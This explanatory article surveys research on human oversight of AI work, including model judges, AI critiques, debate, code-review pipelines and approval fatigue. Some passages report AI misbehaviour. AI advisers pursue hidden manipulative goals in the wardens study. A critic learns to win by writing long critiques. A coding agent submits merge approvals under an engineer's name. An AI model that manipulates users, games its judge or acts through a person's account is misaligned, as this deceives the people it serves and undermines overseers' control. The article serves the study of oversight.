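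Such a guarantee reduces coverage. In the experiments on summaries, with a target of 90% agreement, the cascade met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 trials but gave a verdict on only 55.7% of cases. Accepting GPT-4's verdict whenever the model gave it a probability of at least 90% covered 89.6% of cases, but met the target in only 42% of trials because the model was overconfident. These judges are now old, and better ones should leave fewer cases undecided.

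Dussert (2026), in *Who judges the judges?*, proposes sending an item to a person when several judges disagree, but has not yet tested the rule. On 49 annotated examples, the four small models meant to serve as judges agreed with the annotations between 51.5% and 69.1% of the time. The rule also can't catch errors that all the judges share, so it would not have sent a person the items on which all of Kohli's judges gave the same wrong answer.

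### When most flags are false alarms

Escalation also fails if it sends people too many sound outputs. MagicSchool AI, which makes AI tools for schools, uses model judges to look for problems such as unsafe advice, false claims and excessive praise. Analysts read what the judges flag and decide whether the product needs to change. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) reports that the judges flagged 140,000 failures in 2.5 million evaluations over six months, and that a second model confirmed only 6% of them.

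The second model may have been wrong about some of those cases. But the team also checked flags on a benchmark of 2,482 artificial cases, and only 24 of the 4,002 flags were real failures. An analyst would have had to read about 167 flags to find each real failure. Another time, a vendor's upgrade to a judge model cut the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in a day, and the team spent time confirming that the product had not become worse.

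Rohlfs and colleagues chose a judge model for each kind of failure and rewrote many of the rubrics so that borderline or isolated problems would pass. For most checks, they also ran the same judge up to five times and alerted analysts only if every run reported a failure. After these changes, 43 of 88 flags on the benchmark were for real failures. The judges found more real failures than before with about a fiftieth of the flags, probably in part because the team had matched the models to the checks.

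The team tested whether the judges had simply become lenient by giving them 570 artificial cases with severe faults, and the judges caught every one. But those faults were deliberately obvious. If a judge detects a subtle fault in 80% of runs and the runs are independent, all five will report it only 33% of the time. Cases with split verdicts no longer reach the main queue, but the system keeps them in a separate record where analysts can still look at them.

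This tradeoff may make sense for MagicSchool, whose judges review past outputs to improve the product and don't decide what students see. A separate system sends teachers real-time alerts. A team might accept far more false alarms on the checkout page, where one missed fault can result in many customers being charged twice.

### How the Claude Code team reviews changes

Anthropic's Claude Code team combines most of these options. Claude writes about 90% of the team's codebase, according to *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026). The team wants to merge most changes into the main code with at most one person involved, who can be the author, without increasing incidents or reverts (changes that someone has to undo).

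Before the author opens a pull request (a formal proposal to merge a change), Claude runs the tests and builds the software, and a second agent reviews the change in a fresh context. Every pull request then goes through another set of automated tests, and a failure blocks the merge. Several agents search for bugs in parallel, and others vote on each finding. Another AI review looks for security problems. Any unresolved finding from the bug or security review also blocks the merge.

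A classifier then requires zero, one or two people to approve the change, depending on the risk. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026) lists parts of the code that always need a person's approval: billing, the automatic updater and the files that configure the automated tests. Under these rules, the checkout fix would go to a person, but a change to a general retry setting might not.

After approval, a merge queue reruns the checks against the latest version of the main code. New features typically start behind a switch, and Anthropic employees use them before a gradual public release. The author and an on-call engineer watch for problems and can turn a feature off or revert the change.

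This goes further than Anthropic's earlier practice. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* announced that the share of pull requests with substantive review comments had risen from 16% to 54%, but people still decided whether to approve them. Agents now often respond to the comments too. Osmani (2026) writes in *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* that an agent may already have fixed a problem the reviewer found by the time the author returns to the pull request.

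From June to September 2026, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. If the number had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, the team would still have reverted 20% more changes. The figures are the company's own and there was no control group, so better models, smaller changes or better tests could account for some of the improvement. The revert figures also leave out faults that nobody has noticed.

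InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports several weaknesses in the process. One pull request went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, the AI reviewer spent most of its effort on code that predated the change, and the team still lacks a control it wants. According to paddo, the team now stops the reviewer after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change. The team also tests any change to the reviewer on past incidents.

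InfoQ also reports the team's claim that nobody keeps a complete mental model of the codebase, which other developers are now testing. Wang acknowledges that code review is also meant to build a shared understanding of the code. If people read few changes, they may know less about the surrounding code when the classifier sends them a risky one. They would then have the authority to stop the change but lack what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access.

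paddo, a developer who uses a similar process, objects that every AI reviewer in it is Claude. Over five weeks, paddo's own logs recorded 51 reviews in which another company's model checked a change that Claude had already reviewed, and 29 of those reviews found a serious bug. One was a refund that the code counted twice after a payment request timed out. About a quarter of the other models' findings were wrong.

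These numbers are rough, as paddo admits. The 29 reviews covered only about 10 changes, and 12 of them were of a single pull request. Some of the bugs may have entered the code after Claude's review. The numbers also include no comparison with a second review by Claude, which might have found some of the same bugs. In the programming experiment by Xiang and colleagues, Codex fixed most of its own failing drafts when it looked at them again.

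Other teams can now adopt parts of the process. Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* describes a policy file that sets how many people must approve changes to each part of a codebase, and where Claude may approve instead. If several rules apply, the software uses the strictest. It reads the policy from the main version of the code, so a pull request shouldn't be able to relax the rules for its own approval.

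A rule that requires a person's approval is of little use if an agent can act through that person's account. Pipeline Mag's *Agent Approvals Logged as the Tech Lead's* (2026), an AI-written summary of a paper by Adam Manji, describes this happening at the start-up Bashi AI. Of 263 merges that required a second person's approval, 71 rested only on approvals that a coding agent had submitted under Manji's name. Manji kept no record of which approvals were personal decisions, so nobody could identify them later. Separate accounts for agents would have prevented this.

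### What other software teams report

A survey by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering leaders, suggests that few teams have rules as detailed as Anthropic's. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports answers from 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and benefits if the results make human review look overstretched.

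Although 47% of respondents said their organisations rely on coding agents to review code that those agents wrote, 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before it merges. But 58% said they understand what the code is meant to do but not every detail, and another 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests.

To review by risk, these teams would need to know which changes are risky. In the survey, 68% of respondents said reviewers don't consistently know which changes need closer scrutiny, and only 18% said reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how far a change's effects could spread. Only 22% said their organisations track defects that reach production, which a team would have to do to find out what its risk rules miss. These are respondents' impressions of their own workplaces, so they are a better guide to how teams see the problem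 than to how many faults get through.

CodeRabbit's chief executive, Harjot Gill, told Kerner that changes to payments, access rules, database structure and shared interfaces should go to an engineer responsible for that area. At CodeRabbit, most low-risk changes ship without human review. The company also records the defects each engineer introduces. If an engineer ships risky changes without asking for a review, a person must review that engineer's changes until their record improves.

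### Human checkpoints in social science research

A study of AI-assisted social science has a comparison group, which the Claude Code figures lack. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026) had AI agents carry out projects from research question to draft paper, using four datasets on health and population. The main experiment had 200 runs, all with Claude Sonnet 4.6. In half of them, the agents wrote their own code for the data work and moved from stage to stage without human involvement.

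In the other half, fixed programs prepared the data and produced the estimates, and a person had to approve the work at three points. The person chose the research question, then reviewed the identification strategy, which is the argument for why a statistical comparison shows cause and effect. Both decisions came before the results were visible, so an attractive finding could not influence them. Finally, the person decided whether to publish.

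Three experts found at least one critical failure in 72% of runs without these controls and 16% of runs with them. The gap was widest for a population register from Qing-dynasty China, where the failure rate fell from 88% to 16%. That dataset appears in very little published research, so the model had probably seen little about it in training. Unfamiliar material may therefore be a good reason to have a person review the work, although four datasets are too few to establish this.

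Because the two groups differed in both the human decisions and the fixed programs, Zhu and colleagues separated these two factors in another 80 runs on two of the datasets.

| | With human decisions | Without human decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed programs | 20% failed | 35% failed |
| Code written by the model | 45% failed | 70% failed |

Each figure comes from only 20 runs, so 20% and 35% differ by three runs. Still, both measures seem to help, and fixed programs helped at least as much as the people did.

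The results also depend on how the researchers counted refusals. If a person declined to publish a flawed study, the researchers recorded the run as a success because the flaw had gone no further. In one such run, the agents compared rural residents who gained health insurance with urban residents who did not. The two groups had been diverging before the insurance began, which undermined the comparison. Early drafts understated the problem, and the person refused publication.

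That reasonably measures whether oversight stops bad research, but not how often the process produces good research. In 35% of the runs with human decisions, the identification strategy was not credible, more than twice the share that counted as failures. Refusals presumably account for much of the difference. The experts were not supposed to know which group a run came from, but a record that ended in a refusal would have revealed it. Zhu and colleagues did not measure how long people spent on each decision or whether different people would have decided the same way.

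## AI critiques that help a person judge

An AI critique can help a person review a change by giving them a specific possible fault to check, so they don't have to search for an unknown one. Without a critique, the developer of the checkout page has six changed files and a general worry that one of them contains a mistake. With one, they might read that a particular line resends a timed-out payment request without the order number, so the payment provider can't recognise the repeat. The developer can then read that line, look up the provider's rules and decide within minutes whether the critique is right.

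An AI critique helps only if the developer can verify its points. Suppose a developer working alone finds 40% of serious faults, while a critic names 70% of them. If the developer can confirm 90% of the critic's correct points, they find 63% of the faults from the critique. They also find 40% of the faults it left out, for a total of 75%. If they can confirm only half of the correct points, the total falls to 47%, slightly better than the 40% they would find alone. Overconfidence in the critique can also reduce the total. A developer who confirms 90% of its correct points but barely looks further, finding only 10% of the faults it left out, ends up with 66%.

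### Planting bugs to train CriticGPT

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained a GPT-4 model called CriticGPT to find faults in code written by ChatGPT. Their paper, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, was the first large study of critiques on realistic work. CriticGPT quotes a passage and comments on it. In one example, ChatGPT was asked to write a function that opens files only inside a folder called "/safedir". Its code checked whether the file's path began with that name, and CriticGPT commented that a folder with a similar name would also pass. Many programmers would overlook this flaw, but anyone can confirm it, because "/safedir2" begins with "/safedir".

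Training a critic with human ratings brings back the original difficulty, since raters may not know whether an obscure objection is right and may not notice what a critique missed. McAleese and colleagues addressed this by paying contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT. The contractors then described each bug as if they had found it in a code review. To keep the bugs hard to find, they also checked that an existing critic missed each one at least once in three attempts, although the researchers did not enforce this strictly.

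The same contractor then compared several critiques of the altered code, including their own description of the bug. They rated whether each critique caught the planted bug, whether it missed other serious problems, whether it contained invented bugs or trivial complaints, and how helpful it was overall. The researchers trained a reward model on the overall ratings and used it to train the critic, as in ordinary RLHF.

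Knowing about one bug for certain gave contractors a reference for comparing critiques, and they agreed with each other more when they had one. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse in automated tests, even on naturally occurring bugs.

For comparison, contractors with a median of five years' Python experience also wrote critiques. They typically spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code and could run it. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the contractors did. Raters who didn't know who had written each critique preferred the models' critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time on planted bugs, and 63% of the time on code with naturally occurring errors.

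Neither set of bugs gives a neutral comparison. The planted bugs favoured CriticGPT because they resembled its training data, while the natural errors favoured people because a human rater had already caught them. The researchers thought the contractors did worse mainly because they made fewer comments, and also because they sometimes didn't know the software libraries involved. They acknowledged that some people could surely beat the models. Raters may also prefer a critique for its style, so their preferences don't measure how often critiques catch bugs.

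### What people added to the critic

In another condition, contractors started from CriticGPT's comments and could delete, edit or add to them. They often deleted comments but added them less often. Their critiques were much more complete than those contractors wrote alone, but no more complete than CriticGPT's. They contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's critiques, but more than those contractors wrote alone. The contractors therefore seem to have helped mostly by rejecting false claims rather than by finding bugs CriticGPT had missed.

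McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called "flawless", most of which wasn't code. Where the critic reported a problem, a contractor who could see the critique reviewed the answer. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% received similarly poor ratings.

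Part of that gap may come from how the cases were selected, because the critic had already flagged the answers in the first group as suspicious. Some contractors may also have accepted criticisms they would have rejected after more thought. Still, a critic that directs people to answers worth a second look is useful even if it doesn't improve their judgement of each one.

### Longer critiques and false claims

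A critic that makes more claims is more likely to mention the real bug, and also more likely to invent one. McAleese and colleagues controlled this balance with a search. For each piece of code, the software generated 28 candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest value of

reward score + bonus × number of quoted passages.

When the bonus is low, the chosen critique is short and cautious. Raising the bonus yields a critique that covers more of the code but contains more spurious complaints. The researchers didn't know which setting would help raters most.

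The best length for a critique depends partly on how many critiques a person has to read. Suppose a short critique identifies a serious bug 60% of the time and contains one false claim on average, while a long one identifies it 80% of the time and contains four. If each false claim takes five minutes to rule out, a developer would spend 20 minutes on the false claims in a long critique, which is probably worthwhile for a change to payment code. If forty changes are waiting for review, the developer would spend more than 13 hours on false claims with long critiques, compared with a little over three hours with short ones.

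Checking a claim may also take far longer in current software than in this study, which used short pieces of code in a single file. McAleese and colleagues did not investigate bugs spread across many lines. To verify a claim about the double charge, the developer might have to follow a payment through all six files.

### Checking an AI's assessment

Later experiments show that people can miss many errors even when they review an AI system's assessments directly. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI judge's assessments of teaching videos, including some assessments with planted errors. They caught 44% of the errors and objected to 10% of the correct assessments. They caught 51% of the false positives, where the judge wrongly marked something as present, but 40% of the false negatives, where it wrongly marked something as absent.

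The experts also gave their own ratings, which they could revise. They changed 21% of these ratings when the AI's assessment contained a planted error and 17% when it was correct, so they usually kept their ratings in both cases. An expert who recognises an error in an AI's assessment may ignore it, which protects that expert's rating but leaves the error uncorrected for others.

The form of assistance can matter a great deal. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) studied people who used AI to choose the legal provision when reporting illegal content under the European Union's Digital Services Act. Some received conventional explanations, while others received "evaluative" assistance, which usually means evidence for and against several options instead of a defense of one recommendation. When the AI was wrong, the odds of choosing the right provision were about eleven times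 higher with evaluative assistance. For example, if 30% of people chose correctly with conventional explanations, about 82% would do so with evaluative assistance.

The estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range of about four to 28 times. People also did much worse when the AI's suggestion was a near miss than when it was clearly outside the scope of the case. Likewise, a wrong critique is probably most dangerous when it is plausible, because nothing prompts the reader to doubt it.

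A second model can also comment on an AI adviser rather than on finished work. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) had 120 people make decisions, such as whom to hire or how to invest, after talking to an AI adviser. Some advisers had a hidden goal, such as selling a fund with a high fee. In half the groups, another model, called a warden, read the conversation and sent the person private warnings but couldn't block the adviser. The manipulative advisers achieved their hidden goals 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% with one, even though the warden was a weaker model than the adviser.

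The warnings also lowered honest advisers' success rate by 8.6 percentage points. In the hiring task, the warden too often flagged ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as manipulation, and its benefit there was too small to be statistically clear. Warnings did less harm when the person had a cautious alternative. For example, people warned about giving a coding agent access to a folder often offered to upload particular files instead.

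### Debate between two models

If a person can't tell whether a critique is right, another model can criticise it. Debate builds on this idea by having two models argue for opposing answers, while a judge who knows less than they do decides between them. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems more capable than people, on the premise that telling a convincing lie is harder than refuting one.

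Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer and the judge may question it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that someone deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy. This applies, for example, to a developer who reads only the coding agent's account of its change.

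Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested debate and consultancy on questions about science fiction stories. The models could read the story but the judges could not. In each of three rounds, two debaters wrote up to 150 words each, or one consultant wrote up to 300, so judges received the same amount of text. A program marked quotations that matched the story, and judges knew to trust only those. The consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time.

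Human judges chose the correct one of two answers 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after a consultancy and 60% with no help. Selecting more persuasive arguments made AI judges more accurate in debates but less accurate in consultancies. A persuasive debater faced an equally persuasive opponent, while a persuasive consultant defending a wrong answer faced only the judge. Human judges in consultancies most often erred because they failed to get the consultant to reveal the key quotations.

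The verified quotations probably mattered a great deal. Khan and colleagues note that without them, a debater could invent a version of the story in which its answer was right, and the judge would have no way to find out. Also, the judges' only disadvantage was that they hadn't read the story, and a debater can supply a missing passage more easily than it can make up for a skill the judge lacks.

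In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate on a wider range of problems, using AI models as judges and nine sets of questions that included mathematics, logic and science. Debate beat consultancy on all nine sets. But when the judges had the same information as the debaters, debate gave them little or no advantage over answering the question themselves. When the judges lacked an article that the debaters could read, debate helped all but the weakest judge, though giving the judge the article helped more.

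### Letting the adviser choose its side

Making a consultant defend an assigned answer poorly reflects ordinary use, where a model normally argues for the answer it thinks is right. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that forcing the consultant to defend an answer it wouldn't endorse can make consultancy look weaker than it is. In open consultancy, the model chooses which answer to defend.

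Kenton and colleagues compared open consultancy, where one model argues for the answer it would choose, with open debate, where a second model argues against that answer. In open consultancy, judges found the model about equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. In open debate, they were much better at rejecting the first model's wrong answers but somewhat more likely to reject its right ones.

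Overall accuracy can hide this difference. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time. After a consultancy, a judge accepts 95% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. After a debate, the judge accepts 88% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones. The judge is correct about 88% of the time with consultancy and 84% with debate, but rejects half of the wrong answers with debate and only a fifth with consultancy. If an engineer simply reviews each rejected answer, debate may be the better choice for the checkout page despite its lower accuracy.

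### Newer debates with human judges

People often come to a debate with an opinion, unlike Khan's judges, who knew nothing about the story. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) recruited people with either mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 and had them judge factual claims about it. Debate improved their accuracy, while hearing from a single consultant slightly reduced it. The decline was larger among people with mainstream views, whose accuracy fell from 63.4% to 55.9%.

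The largest recent experiment had a similar result. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people to judge claims about little-known developments in science and technology. About half began with a false belief about the general topic, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed. Each person chose between two more specific claims, read one exchange written by Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

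| Study | Before or without debate | After debate | Before or without consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | 60% | 88% | 60% | 78% |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% | 57.6% | 51.3% | 48.8% |

In all three studies, judges were about 9 or 10 percentage points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. The improvement over their starting point varied much more, and was largest where the models could quote from a text the judges had not seen.

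The last row needs some caution. The debate group happened to start 10 points lower than the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve. With groups of about 90 and 80 people, the difference between their final scores could easily be due to chance. After the debate, people were right only 57.6% of the time on two-option questions, not much better than guessing. Debate corrected some false beliefs, but a single judge with that record isn't reliable enough to approve important work.

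Combining judges' verdicts helped. When Carro and colleagues reanalysed individual verdicts as group votes weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after. Keeping only verdicts with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 raised accuracy from 61.3% to 75.0%, but left only 27.6% of the verdicts, so most cases would still have to be decided another way.

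AI judges benefited less reliably than people. When no beliefs were planted, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after it read debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. Both models started out far more accurate than the human judges. A judge that already answers most questions correctly has less to gain from a debate, and a persuasive case for the wrong answer can still mislead it.

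Debate therefore has the clearest advantage over a single adviser when the adviser may be wrong and the models have evidence that the judge lacks but can confirm. Two models arguing about the checkout page could quote lines of code for the developer to read. But if the dispute depended on whether the payment provider ignores repeated requests, neither model could settle it by arguing.

### Four reviewers and one AI critique

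A critique can influence a person's verdict even when it doesn't include one. The faults it lists, and their order and detail, may become the reader's starting point. Psychologists call the influence of such a starting point anchoring.

*Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (Wang, Spinde and colleagues, October 2026) gives a small example involving one paper that a machine learning conference had rejected. The conference's four reviewers had rated the paper 3, 6, 6 and 8 on a ten-point scale. ChatGPT 5.1 wrote a detailed critique of it without a rating, and four newly recruited people used the critique to rate the paper. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. On this conference's scale, 5 is just below the acceptance threshold and 6 is just above it.

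Only two of the four opened the paper itself. All four found the task easier than an ordinary review, and three thought they did better work. The fourth, one of the two who had read the paper, thought their own work was worse and worried that the critique might be biased.

Wang and colleagues offer anchoring only as a possible explanation for the similar ratings, and there are several others. Two people who read the same critique and nothing else have the same information, so they might agree without anchoring. The researchers had also chosen the paper partly because its original reviewers disagreed, which made it likely that any four new reviewers would disagree less. The original reviewers also gave their ratings after the paper's authors had replied to criticism, and the new reviewers never saw that exchange.

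With one paper and four people, the study can't separate these explanations, show how often they occur, or show which ratings were better. A useful follow-up would randomly assign many reviewers to read each paper with or without a critique, and have some record a rating before seeing the critique. If anchoring is responsible, reviewers who rate first should differ more from each other than those who see the critique first.

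The researchers also asked ChatGPT which rating its own critique supported and whether the critique had any faults. ChatGPT found no faults and chose 8, a recommendation to accept, although the same critique had led four people to a borderline rating. The 8 isn't good evidence of self-preference, because ChatGPT also chose 8 for two of the four human reviews. But it found faults in all four of those reviews. A person who relied on ChatGPT to check the critique would have received no warning about it, whatever its quality.

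A shorter critique might influence readers less, but Wang and colleagues note that it could also leave out evidence they need. A developer reviewing the checkout page could spend a few minutes looking for the most likely serious fault before opening the AI's review. At least some of the search would then be independent of the AI, though this would take up part of the time the critique was meant to save.

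### Use outside research

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) states that there is "no documented case" of frontier AI developers using scalable oversight protocols in production. That seems correct for debate. The closest example is a research experiment at Google DeepMind. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems and to criticise its own solutions, with a weaker model as the judge.

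That experiment is also a reason for caution about deploying debate. Without a word limit, the critic learned to write long critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. A limit of up to 150 words stopped this, but also kept the critic from fully explaining complicated objections. A company using debate on real work would have to find such problems without the known answers that let the researchers measure them.

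The claim is true of critiques only in the narrow sense that the Claude Code team's agents already write them in everyday use. The team's published figures don't show whether people judge a code change more accurately with the AI's review than without it, let alone whether critiques let people supervise work they couldn't otherwise judge, which is the purpose of scalable oversight.

Missing documentation is also weak evidence about what companies do internally, since they don't publish every detail of how their raters work. Bodkin and colleagues are promoting their own proposal, audits in which staff must explain AI-written work without AI help. The claim supports their case that existing methods leave a gap.

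Bodkin and colleagues argue that the volume of AI output will overwhelm human oversight well before the work becomes too difficult for experts to understand. Critiques can reduce the time spent searching for faults, but someone still has to check each point. They quote an OpenAI researcher, known online as roon, who says staff have no real choice but to ask another copy of the model to read what the first one produced. The second copy may well find real bugs, but no person is then doing what the contractors working with CriticGPT did, which was to confirm the model's claims and reject the bugs it made up.

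## How people judge work that has already been checked

Plant operators faced the same problem as developers decades before coding agents existed. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) wrote that once computers ran an industrial process, people still had to check that the automatic system was working and take over when it was not. She argued that automation made both jobs harder.

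Someone who only watches a process gradually loses the ability to run it. Manual skill deteriorates without use, and so does the knowledge needed to diagnose a fault. Yet operators usually have to take over because something unusual has happened, which requires more skill than normal running. Bainbridge also reported a worry that the automated plants of the time depended on people who had once run them by hand, which later operators would never have done.

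Operators who take over also need to know what the process is doing at that moment. Researchers now call this knowledge situation awareness. Operators who controlled a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their turn to learn this, but someone who has to step in suddenly has no time to do so.

Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display where little happened. Making people keep a log doesn't solve this, because they can copy down readings without taking them in.

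Engineers install a computer because it controls the process better than a person can, and then ask a person to check it, which Bainbridge called an impossible task. If the computer weighs more factors than the operator can follow, and does so faster, the operator can judge only whether its decisions seem broadly acceptable.

Code review is easier than plant control in one way, because the checkout change can wait while the developer works out what it does. But the developer didn't write the change and has to understand it from scratch, as with each of the other forty changes.

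### Trusting a pass

A good check changes which faults a reviewer sees. In the earlier example of a check with an 80% hit rate, only about 2.3% of the outputs that passed were faulty. A developer who read forty changes a day that had passed would see about one with a fault. That fault would probably be hard to spot, since the check would have caught most of the obvious ones, and the developer would be looking for it in work that reads well and is nearly always fine.

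Some trust in the check is reasonable under those conditions. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough independent checking. People may follow a wrong prompt, or they may miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article, cites flight-simulator studies that recorded error rates of around 55% when pilots had the information to catch the mistake. With the checkout change, missing a problem is the more likely error because nothing on the screen suggests one.

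Programmers are also better at confirming sound work than at rejecting faulty work. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026), Kaufman and Murali showed 86 Python programmers short functions, each with an assertion written by a language model. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a result doesn't meet a stated condition. The programmers recognized 74% of the correct assertions as correct, but only 49% of the incorrect ones as incorrect. Their average confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases.

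In one of the paper's examples, a function checks whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given distance. The assertion compares only numbers with different values, so it misses identical numbers, which have a distance of zero. It looks right unless the reader thinks of a list that contains the same number twice.

Explanations in plain language did not improve accuracy overall. Explanations that did not match the assertion made people less accurate than good explanations did. They also raised average confidence to 4.25, from 3.99 with no explanation. The models that wrote the assertions are now old, and newer ones should make fewer mistakes. But having fewer mistakes doesn't make the remaining ones easier to see, and readers who rarely find one have less reason to look.

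Surveys suggest that most developers don't read all the AI-generated code they run. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), only 25% of respondents said they thoroughly read every line before running it, and 99.1% had at least once accepted code that later turned out to have a subtle bug. The second figure is less alarming than it looks, since most programmers could probably say the same about their colleagues' code.

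### Thirty-six programmers and a silent defect

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) directly studied how people judge work that has passed automatic checks. They had 36 programmers use a coding agent on six short Python tasks, and controlled what the agent produced. Its code was correct on two tasks, had a silent defect that the checks missed on two others, and had a visible fault that made the checks fail on the last two. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They had to get the checks to pass before handing in a task, but were warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

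One task was to add up each member's charges. The agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but a test with one charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

The researchers distinguish three meanings of oversight. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully participants thought they had checked the work, which they rated after each task. Behavioural oversight is what they visibly did to look for evidence beyond the agent's first output, such as rereading the requirements or running their own test. Effective oversight is whether they found and fixed the planted defect.

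Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable result (39%). They failed to fix the other 43, and in 34 of those cases (79%) they had rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence was only slightly higher when they succeeded, so a team could not use it to decide which reviews to repeat.

The participants who missed defects had usually done some checking. The researchers traced how far each attempt got:

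| Stage reached | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26, plus 2 by other routes |

The largest drop was between the first two rows. In 23 cases, participants checked only in a general way, for instance by rerunning the example or asking the agent to check its code. These checks might have looked diligent to a colleague, but they were unlikely to reveal the defect. In five other cases, the evidence was on the screen but the participant misread it.

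Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the code and confirming the repair, so five more minutes of checking would not necessarily have revealed the missed defects. Those who caught the defect spent 62% of their time not typing, compared with 43% for those who missed it, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Eye movement and heart rate measurements did not reliably distinguish the two outcomes.

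People's ratings of their own thoroughness were a better indicator of whether they had caught a defect than their confidence was, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. The sixteen participants who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves, on average, almost a point more thorough on the task where they caught the defect.

Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. The exact rates are uncertain because participants rated their own skill, and only six were beginners and only seven were advanced. Experience with AI agents had no detectable relationship with success. Success varied even more between tasks than between people. Participants fixed the refund defect 9 times out of 12, but only 1 in 12 noticed that the code for a class timetable wrongly merged two classes when one began exactly as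 the other ended.

The experiment has no group that reviewed the same code without a passed check, or that believed a person had written it. It therefore measures how often people miss defects in work that has passed, but not how often they miss them because it passed. Some participants also said the tasks felt unimportant, and they might have taken more care with a real payment system.

### After a visible failure

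Several participants said a failure had made them more suspicious of the agent's next work. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with a visible fault, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a failure briefly restores attention and that a single success may be enough to undo the benefit.

The researchers rightly treat this as suggestive, because the 11 tasks came from only six people. The difference persisted after they adjusted for task difficulty. But participants fixed about two in five of the silent defects that came before a visible fault. If the extra care had just worn off, the fix rate should have returned to roughly that level instead of falling to 9%. Chance, or something about those six people, probably explains part of the drop.

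More data supports the improvement between the two halves of the session. Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first three tasks, and 18 of 35 after seeing how their solutions had done. They were no more likely to do extra checking in the second half, but more likely to recognise the defect. The feedback may have taught them what to look for. They had also had more practice, and at least one had begun to suspect a trap, so the experiment can't show how much the feedback contributed.

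### Approving one action after another

Developers also judge what an agent does while it works. A coding agent may ask for permission to run a command or change a file, and a developer may answer dozens of these requests in a day. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission requests, and describes the result as approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97%.

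Most requests are for safe, routine commands, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. If 97% of requests are harmless, a perfectly attentive user would approve 97%. Users did reject 39% of the plans that Claude presented before starting work, so they don't approve everything they see. But users can reject a harmless plan because they don't want it, so the two rates are weak evidence of how well people spot danger.

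Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks in a test environment. Once in each session, it replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused the command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests. The drop is consistent with fatigue, but the testers who got through fifty requests may also have been approving requests faster from the start.

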